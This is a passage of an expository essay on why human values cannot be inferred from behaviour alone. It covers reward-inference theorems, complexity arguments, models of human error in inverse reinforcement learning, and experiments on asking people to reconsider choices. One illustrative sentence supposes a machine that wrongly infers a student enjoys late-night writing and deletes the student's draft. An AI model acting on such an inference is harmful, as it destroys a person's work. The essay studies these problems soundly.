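Someone who acts on Nora's behalf with the wrong account of her values may do her harm. We can measure the harm by the shortfall, which is the difference between the most that anyone could have achieved by her values and what the helper actually achieves. (The technical literature calls this regret, but it has nothing to do with feeling sorry.)

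Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a paper about agents that cannot trust the rewards they observe. If every reward function is possible, then the helper's shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function, whatever policy it follows.

To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m. The worst possible shortfall is then M − m. If the helper achieves a total of V, the shortfall is M − V. Now reverse all the signs. The best achievable total becomes −m and the helper's total becomes −V, so the shortfall is V − m. The two shortfalls add up to the whole gap:

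(M − V) + (V − m) = M − m.

At least one of them must therefore be half of it or more.

For example, suppose a friend orders ten boxes of food for Nora, each containing either fruit or biscuits. A box is worth 1 if it contains what she values and −1 if it does not, so the total ranges from −10 to 10 and can fall short of the best possible total by up to 20. If the friend orders only fruit, the shortfall is either 0 or 20. If the friend orders five boxes of each, the shortfall is 10 whichever she values, and no other order guarantees a smaller one.

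The proof needs only one reward function and its reverse, so ruling out most other values would not help much. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an even smaller example with two states, only one of which is worth being in. An agent that does not know which state that is can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

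This limits what can be guaranteed, but it does not mean that a typical helper will do badly. If a friend is 99% sure that Nora values fruit and orders ten boxes of it, the expected shortfall is only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. But the friend's confidence has to come from something besides Nora's policy, which fits both possibilities equally well.

### Measuring simplicity

Mathematicians have proved many such results, called no-free-lunch theorems, which show that success is impossible without assumptions. The usual response is to assume that simpler hypotheses are more likely. The degenerate accounts of Nora look contrived, so we might expect this assumption to rule them out.

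Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of something. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program can do much better than list them.

The argument that the degenerate pairs are simple has three steps:

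1. Any decomposition can be turned into the policy by a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. No decomposition can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, since otherwise it would yield a shorter one.
2. The policy can be turned into any of the degenerate pairs by another short instruction. For the greedy pair, the instruction is to give 1 to an action if it matches the policy and 0 if it does not, and then to pick the highest number.
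3. The degenerate pairs are therefore only slightly longer than the policy, and no decomposition is much shorter than the policy, so the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum.

Suppose that the shortest program for a person's policy takes a million bits, and that each instruction takes 200 bits. Then no decomposition can be shorter than 999,800 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits. The greedy pair puts nearly all the complexity into the reward function, and the pair that ignores values puts it into the planner, but the total length hardly changes. As Armstrong said in a short talk, the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be things like "humans are fully rational".

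The mirror image of a decomposition is about as simple as the original, because a program can convert one into the other by adding two minus signs. If the sensible account of Nora takes 1,100,000 bits, the length of its mirror image differs by only a few bits.

This depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if these conversions take only a few bits in it. Ordinary languages seem to qualify. For example, a program can pick the highest number by going through a list and keeping the highest so far. But one could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible account of Nora and every other account takes billions of symbols. Changing the language changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as you like. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

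In a note added to a repost of Armstrong's essay, Rohin Shah pointed out that the proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity. He took the result to suggest that other complexity penalties used in machine learning would fail too, but the proof does not establish this.

### Whether the sensible account is more complex

The degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but the argument still has a gap because the sensible account might also be close to it, or even be the shortest of all. The table lists how well established each claim is.

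| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy under some planner | Proved |
| If every reward function is possible, no policy can guarantee less than half the worst shortfall | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any decomposition | Proved for reasonable languages |
| A mirror image is about as long as the original | Proved for reasonable languages |
| The sensible decomposition is clearly longer than the shortest one | Conjectured |

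Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to believe the conjecture. The first is that human mistakes are complicated. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and mistakes would need a lot of numbers to describe how strong the effect is for each kind of good.

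Their second reason is that a person's policy does not determine what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choice is rational in Allais's case, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for one side. Anyone who decomposes Nora's policy therefore adds information about their own background and outlook. Armstrong makes the same point in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, where he says that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy.

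The third reason is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand human rationality, and no one has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

A critic of the paper replied that something can contain more information without being longer to write down. The shortest program for listing the first million square numbers contains the rule for squaring, which also determines the next square. The list does not contain that number, but the rule makes the program shorter. Likewise, the shortest program for Nora's policy might represent what she wants and how she falls short of it. The degenerate pairs would then have to include this sensible account to generate her policy, so they would be slightly longer than the account itself.

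A small difference in complexity can decide between two accounts. The standard way to turn complexity into probability halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit, so an account 20 bits shorter than another starts out about a million times as likely. If the sensible account were the shortest by that much, we could identify it using Occam's razor.

Armstrong answered that the conjecture would require a simple way to work out people's biases from their policy, and that the failure to find one is evidence against it. This evidence is fairly weak, since nobody has written down a person's whole policy, let alone looked for the shortest program that generates it. One can reasonably doubt that such a program would divide neatly into wants and mistakes, but the conjecture remains open.

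The same critic argued that the reasoning would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. They could instead use no starting conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens, much like a planner that ignores values. Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want to predict events, which corresponds to predicting a person's policy. Simplicity is useful for that, but dividing the policy into values and mistakes is a further step.

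Physicists can also observe the same laws under many starting conditions, but we only ever see Nora's planner applied to Nora's values. Paying her to act differently comes close to changing her reward function, but to interpret the result we would need to know how much she cares about money.

### Other penalties

One could also penalise programs for being slow, which seems to count against the greedy account of Nora. To find the action with the highest reward, the planner has to evaluate every action, and each time the reward function computes what Nora would do. With twenty options, the program runs her whole policy twenty times.

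However, the planner that ignores values runs the policy only once, so the penalty does not affect it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the greedy planner can avoid the delay if it can read the reward function's code. When it detects a function that rewards whatever the policy does, it can run the policy once and return the output. The same shortcut works for the anti-greedy planner.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex rules out all three pairs, but this is easily avoided by treating different situations differently. On weekdays, for example, the planner could ignore Nora's values and return her policy, and at weekends it could greedily follow a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann also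 note that most people who suggested this requirement wanted to escape the theorem and had no independent reason to expect values to be as complex as planning.

A commenter on the repost proposed a more promising combination: the reward function should be simple, the planner should be quick to compute, and the planner should be much better than chance at getting what the reward function rewards. This rule excludes all the degenerate pairs and is closer to how we ordinarily think about people. But the commenter acknowledged that it tends to pick out simple side effects of human behaviour, such as increasing entropy, a measure of disorder. Another participant asked what would follow if human activity, for reasons we do not yet understand, were making a dystopia more likely than random behaviour would. The rule might then count the dystopia as something we want.

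### Preferences as a shorter description

In a later discussion with Armstrong, a commenter argued that the idea of preferences helps shorten descriptions. For example, hockey teams switch sides at the start of the second period. If you know that each team wants to get the puck into the other's goal, you need to change only one fact to describe what happens next. If you had only recorded how the players moved, you would have to start again.

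Armstrong replied that the division giving the shortest description is unlikely to be the one that best separates preferences from everything else. He added that people's built-in understanding of other minds makes preferences seem simple to them, and that preferences might not seem simple to an observer who lacks it. He accepted that the question needs empirical work.

The commenter is probably right that preferences shorten many descriptions, but this does not show which parts of a description are preferences. A short description of Nora would probably include a rule that she eats food within reach. The rule could be one of her values, if she likes biscuits but does not care to buy them, or a weakness that she would be glad to lose, and the description is about equally short either way.

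The shortest description of people also might not mention preferences. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor against theories based on preferences. It explains behaviour as the output of a network that completes patterns learned from the surrounding society, and treats acting rationally as one of the things people learn to do. It argues that theories of rational choice need both a mechanism that maximises utility and a separate utility function for every context. This argument counts assumptions rather than measuring the length of a program. A network that had learned a whole society's habits would take a great many numbers to write down.

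*Agents and Devices* (2018) suggests a way to compare describing a system as pursuing a goal with describing it as responding mechanically to its inputs. The method calculates how probable the system's behaviour would be under each description. This can indicate whether a goal is worth attributing. But the method assumes a particular kind of planner, one that takes the best action apart from occasional random slips.

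Even if attributing preferences does shorten descriptions, simplicity still does not rule out the mirror image, in which someone has the opposite preferences and always acts against them. A hockey team that wants to lose, but always does the opposite of what would help it lose, plays just like one that wants to win. A comment on Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares this to measuring temperature. Simplicity does not determine whether hotter things should get higher or lower numbers, and nobody thinks this makes temperature mysterious. Perhaps the mirror image likewise describes the same preferences on an upside-down scale.

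This is a good objection if the numbers are only labels. If a lower number just means "better for Nora", the mirror image and the sensible account agree about her. But someone who wants to help her needs to know which end of the scale is better, just as someone running a bath needs to know which end of the thermometer is hot. We can touch the water to find out which end is hot. To find out which end is better for Nora, we need evidence such as how she feels when she gets what she chose, and her policy alone does not provide it.

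### Normative assumptions

People routinely judge each other's values, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Two examples are "people do not usually want to hurt themselves" and "the last digits of your social security number should not affect what you pay for wine".

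Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that we cannot infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what Nora values may be an ordinary fact about her, even if her behaviour alone does not reveal it. Armstrong's original essay allowed that we might learn more from the wiring of a person's brain, given further assumptions, and his paper with Mindermann describes a poker player whose motives show only in how she reaches her decision.

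People disagree about how many normative assumptions an observer needs. One commenter described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. The mirror-image account implies that the commenter would rather have been stabbed, so this one example seems enough to reject it. Armstrong agreed that any particular account is easy to reject. Assuming that people are neither always rational nor always anti-rational removes the degenerate pairs, and assuming that a certain preference is genuine removes the mirror image. But he thought that huge numbers of other accounts would remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one, and that ruling them all out would in effect mean writing the sensible one by hand.

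The commenter hoped that a machine-learning system could generalise from a large set of such examples, but neither of them established how many examples it would need. If each judgement removed half of the remaining accounts, twenty judgements would reduce a million accounts to one, but real judgements overlap and may remove far fewer. Each judgement also relies on a normative assumption. For example, the sandwich is evidence against the mirror image only if we assume that the commenter did not make it by mistake.

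### Answers from 2026

Recent work has mostly accepted that behaviour is not enough to identify a person's values and asked what other evidence is needed. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce exactly the same records of a person but in which different actions would be best. Any method that chooses an action from the records has the same probability of choosing each action in both worlds. The probabilities of the two best actions cannot add up to more than 1, so in at least one world the method is wrong at least half the time. More records of the same kind do not help, but reliable statements of preference, experiments, or good reasons to exclude one of the worlds can.

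Economists face a version of the problem even when they assume a specific kind of planner. As with Ann's and Bob's bets, different combinations of beliefs and wants can fit the same choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's choices also don't determine how much they care about the future, unless we make further assumptions. When a player is serving in a game, it may be safe to assume a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and then use the player's choices to work out their beliefs.

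Another approach is to assume that people learn. A commenter on Armstrong's original essay imagined a small child repeatedly seated at a table with a cupcake and a cricket. The child eats the cricket the first time and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If we assume that the child is learning to get what it wants, we can infer that it prefers the cupcake without assuming that it was rational to begin with.

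In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analysed one version of this assumption, in which the learner's average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do almost as well as the learner by copying what the learner last did in each situation. But no method is guaranteed to recover the reward function, so the observer may find out that the child prefers the cupcake without ever finding out by how much.

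The assumption also rules out mistakes that people never stop making. If Nora is still accepting her colleague's biscuits after twenty years, an observer who relies on the assumption will eventually have to conclude that declining them would have been no better for her.

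## Assuming a model of human error

An observer who cannot discover a person's mistakes from behaviour can assume what kind of mistakes people make, and then work out what the person values. This is the usual approach in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The observer chooses a planner in advance and looks for the reward functions that would make it produce the person's behaviour.

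According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons in 2000 for studying inverse reinforcement learning. It could model how people and animals learn, and it could give machines reward functions that make them behave well. The second purpose does not require finding anyone's real values. For example, an engineer who wants a machine to imitate a driver can use any rewards that lead to similar driving. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the inferred rewards do have to be the right ones when the aim is to understand a person.

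### The noisy-choice rule

The most common assumption is that people tend to choose what is best for them but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when more is at stake. In symbols, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness uses the same formula. With two options, only the gap between their values matters:

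P(better option) = exp(β × gap) / (exp(β × gap) + 1).

If the gap is 1 and β is 2, this is e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88. Someone who values a box of fruit at 1 and a box of biscuits at 0 will order the fruit about 88% of the time.

An observer can work backwards from Nora's choices. If she orders fruit in 88% of weeks, β × gap must be about 2, which fits a gap of 1 with β = 2 or a gap of 2 with β = 1. As long as β is the same for all her choices, this ambiguity affects only the scale of her values.

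A gap of −1 with β = −2 fits equally well. In this mirror image of the first account, Nora values biscuits at 1 and fruit at 0, but tends to choose whatever she values less. The probability that she orders fruit is 1/(1 + e⁻²), which is again 0.88. Only the assumption that β is positive rules out the mirror image. Almost everyone would accept this assumption, but it does not come from the data.

The rule makes some testable predictions. Suppose that Nora picks fruit over yoghurt 88% of the time and yoghurt over biscuits 73% of the time. With β = 1, the gaps in value are 2 and 1, so fruit is worth 3 more than biscuits to her and she should pick it over them about 95% of the time. If she does so only 60% of the time, the rule does not fit her choices. Her slips show how far apart the options are in value. If she never slipped, an observer could rank the three foods but could not tell how much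 she cared about the differences.

Assuming that β is constant can mislead an observer if it actually varies. Suppose the gap is always 1, but Nora's β falls from 2 in the daytime to 0.5 in the evening, when she is tired. She then picks fruit 62% of the time in the evening, and an observer who still assumes β = 2 will conclude that she cares only a quarter as much about fruit then as she does in the daytime. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a lower β for comparisons in which a cognitive bias is likely, so that they count for less. This can weaken misleading evidence but cannot reverse it, and somebody still has to decide where a bias is likely.

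### When mistakes follow a pattern

Under the noisy-choice rule with a positive β, a person picks whichever of two options they value more at least half the time. The rule therefore cannot describe someone who usually does what they value less. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who relies on the rule will predict the smoking well and conclude that the person values it.

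To handle such cases, Evans and colleagues modelled two systematic sources of error, false belief and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. Thirty days earlier, the $100 counts for 100/31 ≈ $3.23 and the $110 for 110/32 ≈ $3.44. So the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on the day.

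In their main example, Alice is looking for lunch. The nearest place is a doughnut shop, and a second branch of the same shop is on the way to a vegetarian café. Alice sets off for the café but stops at the second branch. To see how discounting could explain this, suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the café is worth 15.

| | Distance from the start | Value as seen from the start | Value as seen from the second branch |
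|---|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop | 3 steps | 6/4 = 1.5 | at most 6/2 = 3 |
| Second doughnut shop | 4 steps | 6/5 = 1.2 | 6 |
| Vegetarian café | 6 steps | 15/7 ≈ 2.1 | 15/3 = 5 |

At the start Alice prefers the café, but at the door of the second branch she prefers the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call an agent like her Naive, because she does not foresee this change. Beth has the same values but is Sophisticated, meaning that she knows she would give in. She takes an eight-step route to the café that avoids the second branch. At the start, the café by this route is worth 15/9 ≈ 1.7 to her, still more than the nearest doughnut.

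An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting can use these routes to tell temptation from preference. Alice would have gone to the nearer shop if she had preferred doughnuts, and she would have walked past the second one if she had cared enough about the café. If the doughnut is worth 6, the value x of the café meal must be more than 10.5, because x/7 has to exceed 1.5, and less than 18, because x/3 has to be below 6. The observer can conclude that Alice values the café meal between 1.75 and 3 times as much as the doughnut she ate.

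The same assumption would help with the traveller. Someone who refuses the $150 package in advance and then buys the three rides one at a time behaves like Alice, while someone who pays the taxi company to ignore their calls behaves like Beth.

False beliefs can explain the same routes. Alice may not have known that the first shop was open, and Beth may have been on her way to a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. When Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one route or the other without any background, they cited false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Another 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen two trips that suggested the walker liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation.

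In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The researchers' program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The experiment tests whether the program's judgements match people's, not whether those judgements are correct.

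A bias can even make behaviour more informative if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who could go for one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person would keep away from the hole whichever reward was larger, so their behaviour would not show which one they wanted. An optimist would take the risk and head for the larger reward.

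Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

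Even with the correct model of a person's bias, we still have to decide which of their conflicting preferences to count as their values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, working out has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after the workout is 30. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted rewards as what the person really values, which favours exercising. This is reasonable, but it is a normative assumption. Skalse and Abate also prove that even an observer who knows exactly how such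 people discount generally cannot identify the best policy from their behaviour.

### Learning the mistakes from data

In 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias rather than choose one. They simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or too cautious. They trained a neural network to learn how each agent planned, then used it to infer the rewards. They scored each method by how much of the available reward someone could collect by acting on the rewards it inferred.

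| Method | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assume the noisy-choice rule | 80% |
| Learn the bias, with rewards known for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| Learn the bias, starting from a rational planner | 85–86% |
| Learn the bias without that starting point | −4% to 3% |

Without an assumption about which direction the agent was aiming, the network in the last row could not distinguish the agent's rewards from their mirror image.

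The two successful versions both assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. One also assumed that the agent is close to rational, and the other that the agent's rewards are already known for most of the tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption about planning is strong, since people probably have different biases in different areas of life. They also found that the network planned imprecisely. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact method recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the two learning methods recovered 86.9% and 86.2%. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

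*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the link between rewards and behaviour from data, and allows the behaviour to be suboptimal in any way. But supervised learning needs examples labelled with the rewards, so somebody must already know what the people in the examples wanted.

### How much a slightly wrong assumption matters

No model of human error will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology. It therefore matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values.

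In the worst case, an observer whose model of a person is slightly wrong can infer values that are very wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that the inferred reward function can be about that far from the true one if the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what the person's actions lead to.

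For example, suppose a student decides each evening whether to study. The effort has a value of −94, and studying brings a benefit of 100 the next day. The student counts tomorrow's rewards at 95% of their value, so studying is worth 0.95 × 100 − 94 = 1. With β = 1, the student studies on 73% of evenings. An observer knows the value of the effort but assumes that the student counts tomorrow's rewards at 97%. To explain the same behaviour, the observer solves 0.97 × V − 94 = 1 and infers a benefit of about 97.9. A helper who uses this benefit with the student's real discounting will calculate that studying is worth 0.95 × 97.9 − 94 ≈ −1 and advise against it.

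This mistake does the student little harm, but it grows with the size of the amounts that nearly cancel. If the effort counted for 9,499 against studying and the benefit was 10,000, studying would still be worth 1, but the helper would calculate a loss of about 195.

Small errors in describing the behaviour can be worse. Someone with β = 2 who values fruit 0.001 more than biscuits picks fruit 50.05% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.95% of the time. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their values are as far apart as possible on Skalse and Abate's scale. Neither person would lose much from a mistake, which is a reason to be cautious about the scale. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of strange reward functions is enough to make a model fail their test, and that the results might improve if an observer could rule out implausible values beforehand.

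Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too proved that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference, but their proof relies on a person whose behaviour is distorted at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. They then added an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never lead them to choose vanilla. Under this assumption,

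expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × error in the model,

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the error in the model is the average divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities of the person's actions. Improving the model then lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred values can be.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer had to infer where the landing pad was. The estimates steadily improved as the researchers moved the observer's model from near-perfect piloting towards the way people really played. This is encouraging, but the unknown "value" was a single number that the researchers had chosen themselves. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward function fits the behaviour best, and Skalse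 and Abate object that this is rarely true. They add that two reward functions can be numerically similar and still rank policies in opposite orders.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an observer can tolerate a slightly mistaken demonstrator if the noisy-choice rule and some reward function close to the real one would together produce the demonstrator's behaviour. Someone who misjudges the task a little may meet this condition. Alice probably does not, because stopping at the second doughnut shop would be the best plan only under rewards quite unlike her own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model is wrong, the inferred reward function is still well defined but need not be the person's own. The observer may therefore be unable to tell from the calculation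 that the model is wrong.

### Making people fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). In RLHF, people compare pairs of behaviours and a system learns a reward function from their answers.

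Participants learned a driving game in which they lost 1 point per move, gained 1 per coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short clips. They could sensibly judge the clips in at least two ways, by the points scored or by the shortfall from the best possible play. For example, one clip might show a car driving two squares away from the goal and picking up a coin, for a total of −1, and another might show it driving two squares towards the goal, for a total of −2. The first clip has the higher total, but it falls 3 points short of the best possible play because the detour adds four moves and gains only one coin. The second clip has no shortfall.

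The researchers encouraged some participants to judge by the sum and others by the shortfall. They displayed the relevant number beside each clip, trained participants to calculate it, or changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Change | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Answers closer to the rule? | Learned rewards |
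|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Sum | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Number displayed | Shortfall | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training in a different game | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training in a different game | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
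| New question | Sum | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Better |
| New question | Shortfall | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |

The last column compares how often the learned rewards led to near-perfect play. A further experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that moved the car at random. Neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one significantly moved people towards a rule it was not meant to encourage.

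Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. Their experiments cannot test this, because the participants were not reporting their own values. The researchers taught them how many points each thing was worth, then checked whether a system could recover those points. This is a good test of whether a question is clear, but it does not show what happens when people are still deciding what they want and may take the training as guidance.

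People's answers can fit the assumed model more closely without better revealing their values. Training people to use the sum brought their answers much closer to the assumed rule, but the system learned worse rewards from them. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the sum: too many reward functions fit the answers.

Researchers still have good reason to ask more precise questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, although buying the ticket was a bad decision. Someone can believe both, and a researcher who knows which question the person was answering will understand them better. But if we asked Nora which snack has the better immediate outcome, she might well say the biscuit, and if we asked which reflects better decision-making, she might say the fruit. Both answers could be sincere, and a researcher who trained her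 to give only one of them would have decided in advance which to count as her values.

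## Asking people and letting them reconsider

The quickest way to find out whether Nora wants the biscuits she keeps accepting is to ask her. She might say that she wishes she could turn them down, that she regretted the last one, or that she has thought about it and is happy eating biscuits at work. Psychologists and economists have turned this into an experimental method in which they show people what they chose, explain what is odd about it and let them choose again.

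### Treating speech as testimony

One objection to asking people is that speaking is behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to a person's whole policy, which includes everything they would say. If Nora eats a biscuit and then says "I wish I hadn't", the greedy account gives a reward of 1 to eating the biscuit and another 1 to saying those words. An observer could record every conversation she ever has and still fit any values to the record.

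Her words help only if we treat them as being about her values. Suppose we assume that when Nora says she would rather do one thing than another, she usually does value it more. She tells us that she would rather decline the biscuit than eat it, order fruit than order biscuits, and help her friend than make an excuse. The five accounts of her behaviour no longer fit equally well:

| Account of Nora | Reports that match her supposed values |
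|---|---|
| Sensible | 3 of 3 |
| Greedy | 2 of 3 (she values eating the biscuit) |
| Anti-greedy | 1 of 3 (she values only declining the biscuit) |
| Ignores values | None (she values nothing) |
| Mirror image | None (she values the opposite each time) |

If each report independently has a 90% chance of being right, the three reports are 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable on the sensible account as on the greedy one, because the two accounts disagree about one report. They are 9³ = 729 times as probable on the sensible account as on its mirror image, which disagrees with it about all three.

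If each report has only a 10% chance of being right, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the mirror image. We can't learn which percentage to use from anything Nora does or says, because her behaviour also fits an account on which she always says the opposite of what she wants. Trusting reports is therefore a normative assumption, though almost everyone accepts it. Armstrong thought that judging a person's actions one by one would take a huge number of assumptions, whereas this single assumption lets an observer use everything the person says about what they want.

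People's reports can also separate their values from their beliefs. Bob could say how likely he thinks rain is, and Mrs Smith could ask her husband, the surgeon, about her chances instead of having someone offer him bets. His answer would show what he believes if he were candid, but he has good reasons to sound confident when his wife is about to have an operation. James Dreier's proposal to ask Maurice which distinctions he drew also depends on candour.

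### What regret is evidence of

Regret seems harder to fake than a report, and it is about a particular choice. A traveller probably wanted the round trip if they come home delighted, but probably didn't if they come home, add up the fares and feel foolish.

However, people also regret sensible choices. Someone who insures a house that never burns down may wish they had kept the money, but they would be right to insure it again. To learn about values, we should ask whether the person would choose differently knowing only what they knew at the time.

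When we ask also matters. An hour after eating the biscuit, Nora still has the consequences but not the pleasure, so her regret reflects only part of what she values. If she had declined it, she might have spent that hour wishing she had eaten it. If we ask people only afterwards, we will tend to count giving in to temptation as a mistake, much as researchers do when they treat a person's undiscounted rewards as their real values.

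### Arguing about Allais's tickets

In Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais put one of his problems to Leonard Savage, who gave the common pair of answers, which broke an axiom of his own theory. After thinking it over, Savage changed one answer, and he later wrote, "I have corrected an error." Savage had an unusual stake in the axiom, so other people might not react the same way.

Allais's 100 tickets illustrate the case for changing one's choices. In each pair of lotteries, 66 tickets pay the same whichever lottery you choose, so Savage held that you should ignore them. The other 34 tickets offer the same choice in both pairs: $2,400 on every ticket, or $2,500 on 33 tickets and nothing on the last. Someone who takes the safe option in one pair should therefore take it in the other. Allais's defenders reply that the 66 tickets matter because, in the first pair, they make a guaranteed $2,400 possible.

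In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested both arguments. Participants answered a problem of this kind, read an argument for the side they had not taken, and then answered again. Breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note that the study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but that later experiments meeting modern standards support the result.

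In one of these later experiments, 147 people made choices for real money. At first, 87 of them respected the axiom and 60 broke it. Then 32 of the 60 switched to respecting it after reading the case for it, and 33 of the 87 abandoned it after reading the case against. This left 86 people respecting the axiom, one fewer than at first, although 65 had changed their choices.

The experiment is evidence about whether people who answer as Allais expected really mind having turned down a sure thing. Those who read Savage's argument and kept their answers may well mind. But what people endorse after hearing one argument may not be what they value. Each participant read only one, and some of those who changed sides might have changed back if they had read the reply.

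### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict. They count a choice that breaks an axiom as a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding what the axiom implies. Their main experiment had 110 participants, most of them undergraduates, and three stages:

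1. Participants considered six axioms, presented as rules about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. For example, if someone adopted transitivity and then picked A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C on their behalf.
2. They made 33 choices between particular lotteries, which the researchers had selected to tempt people into breaking the rules.
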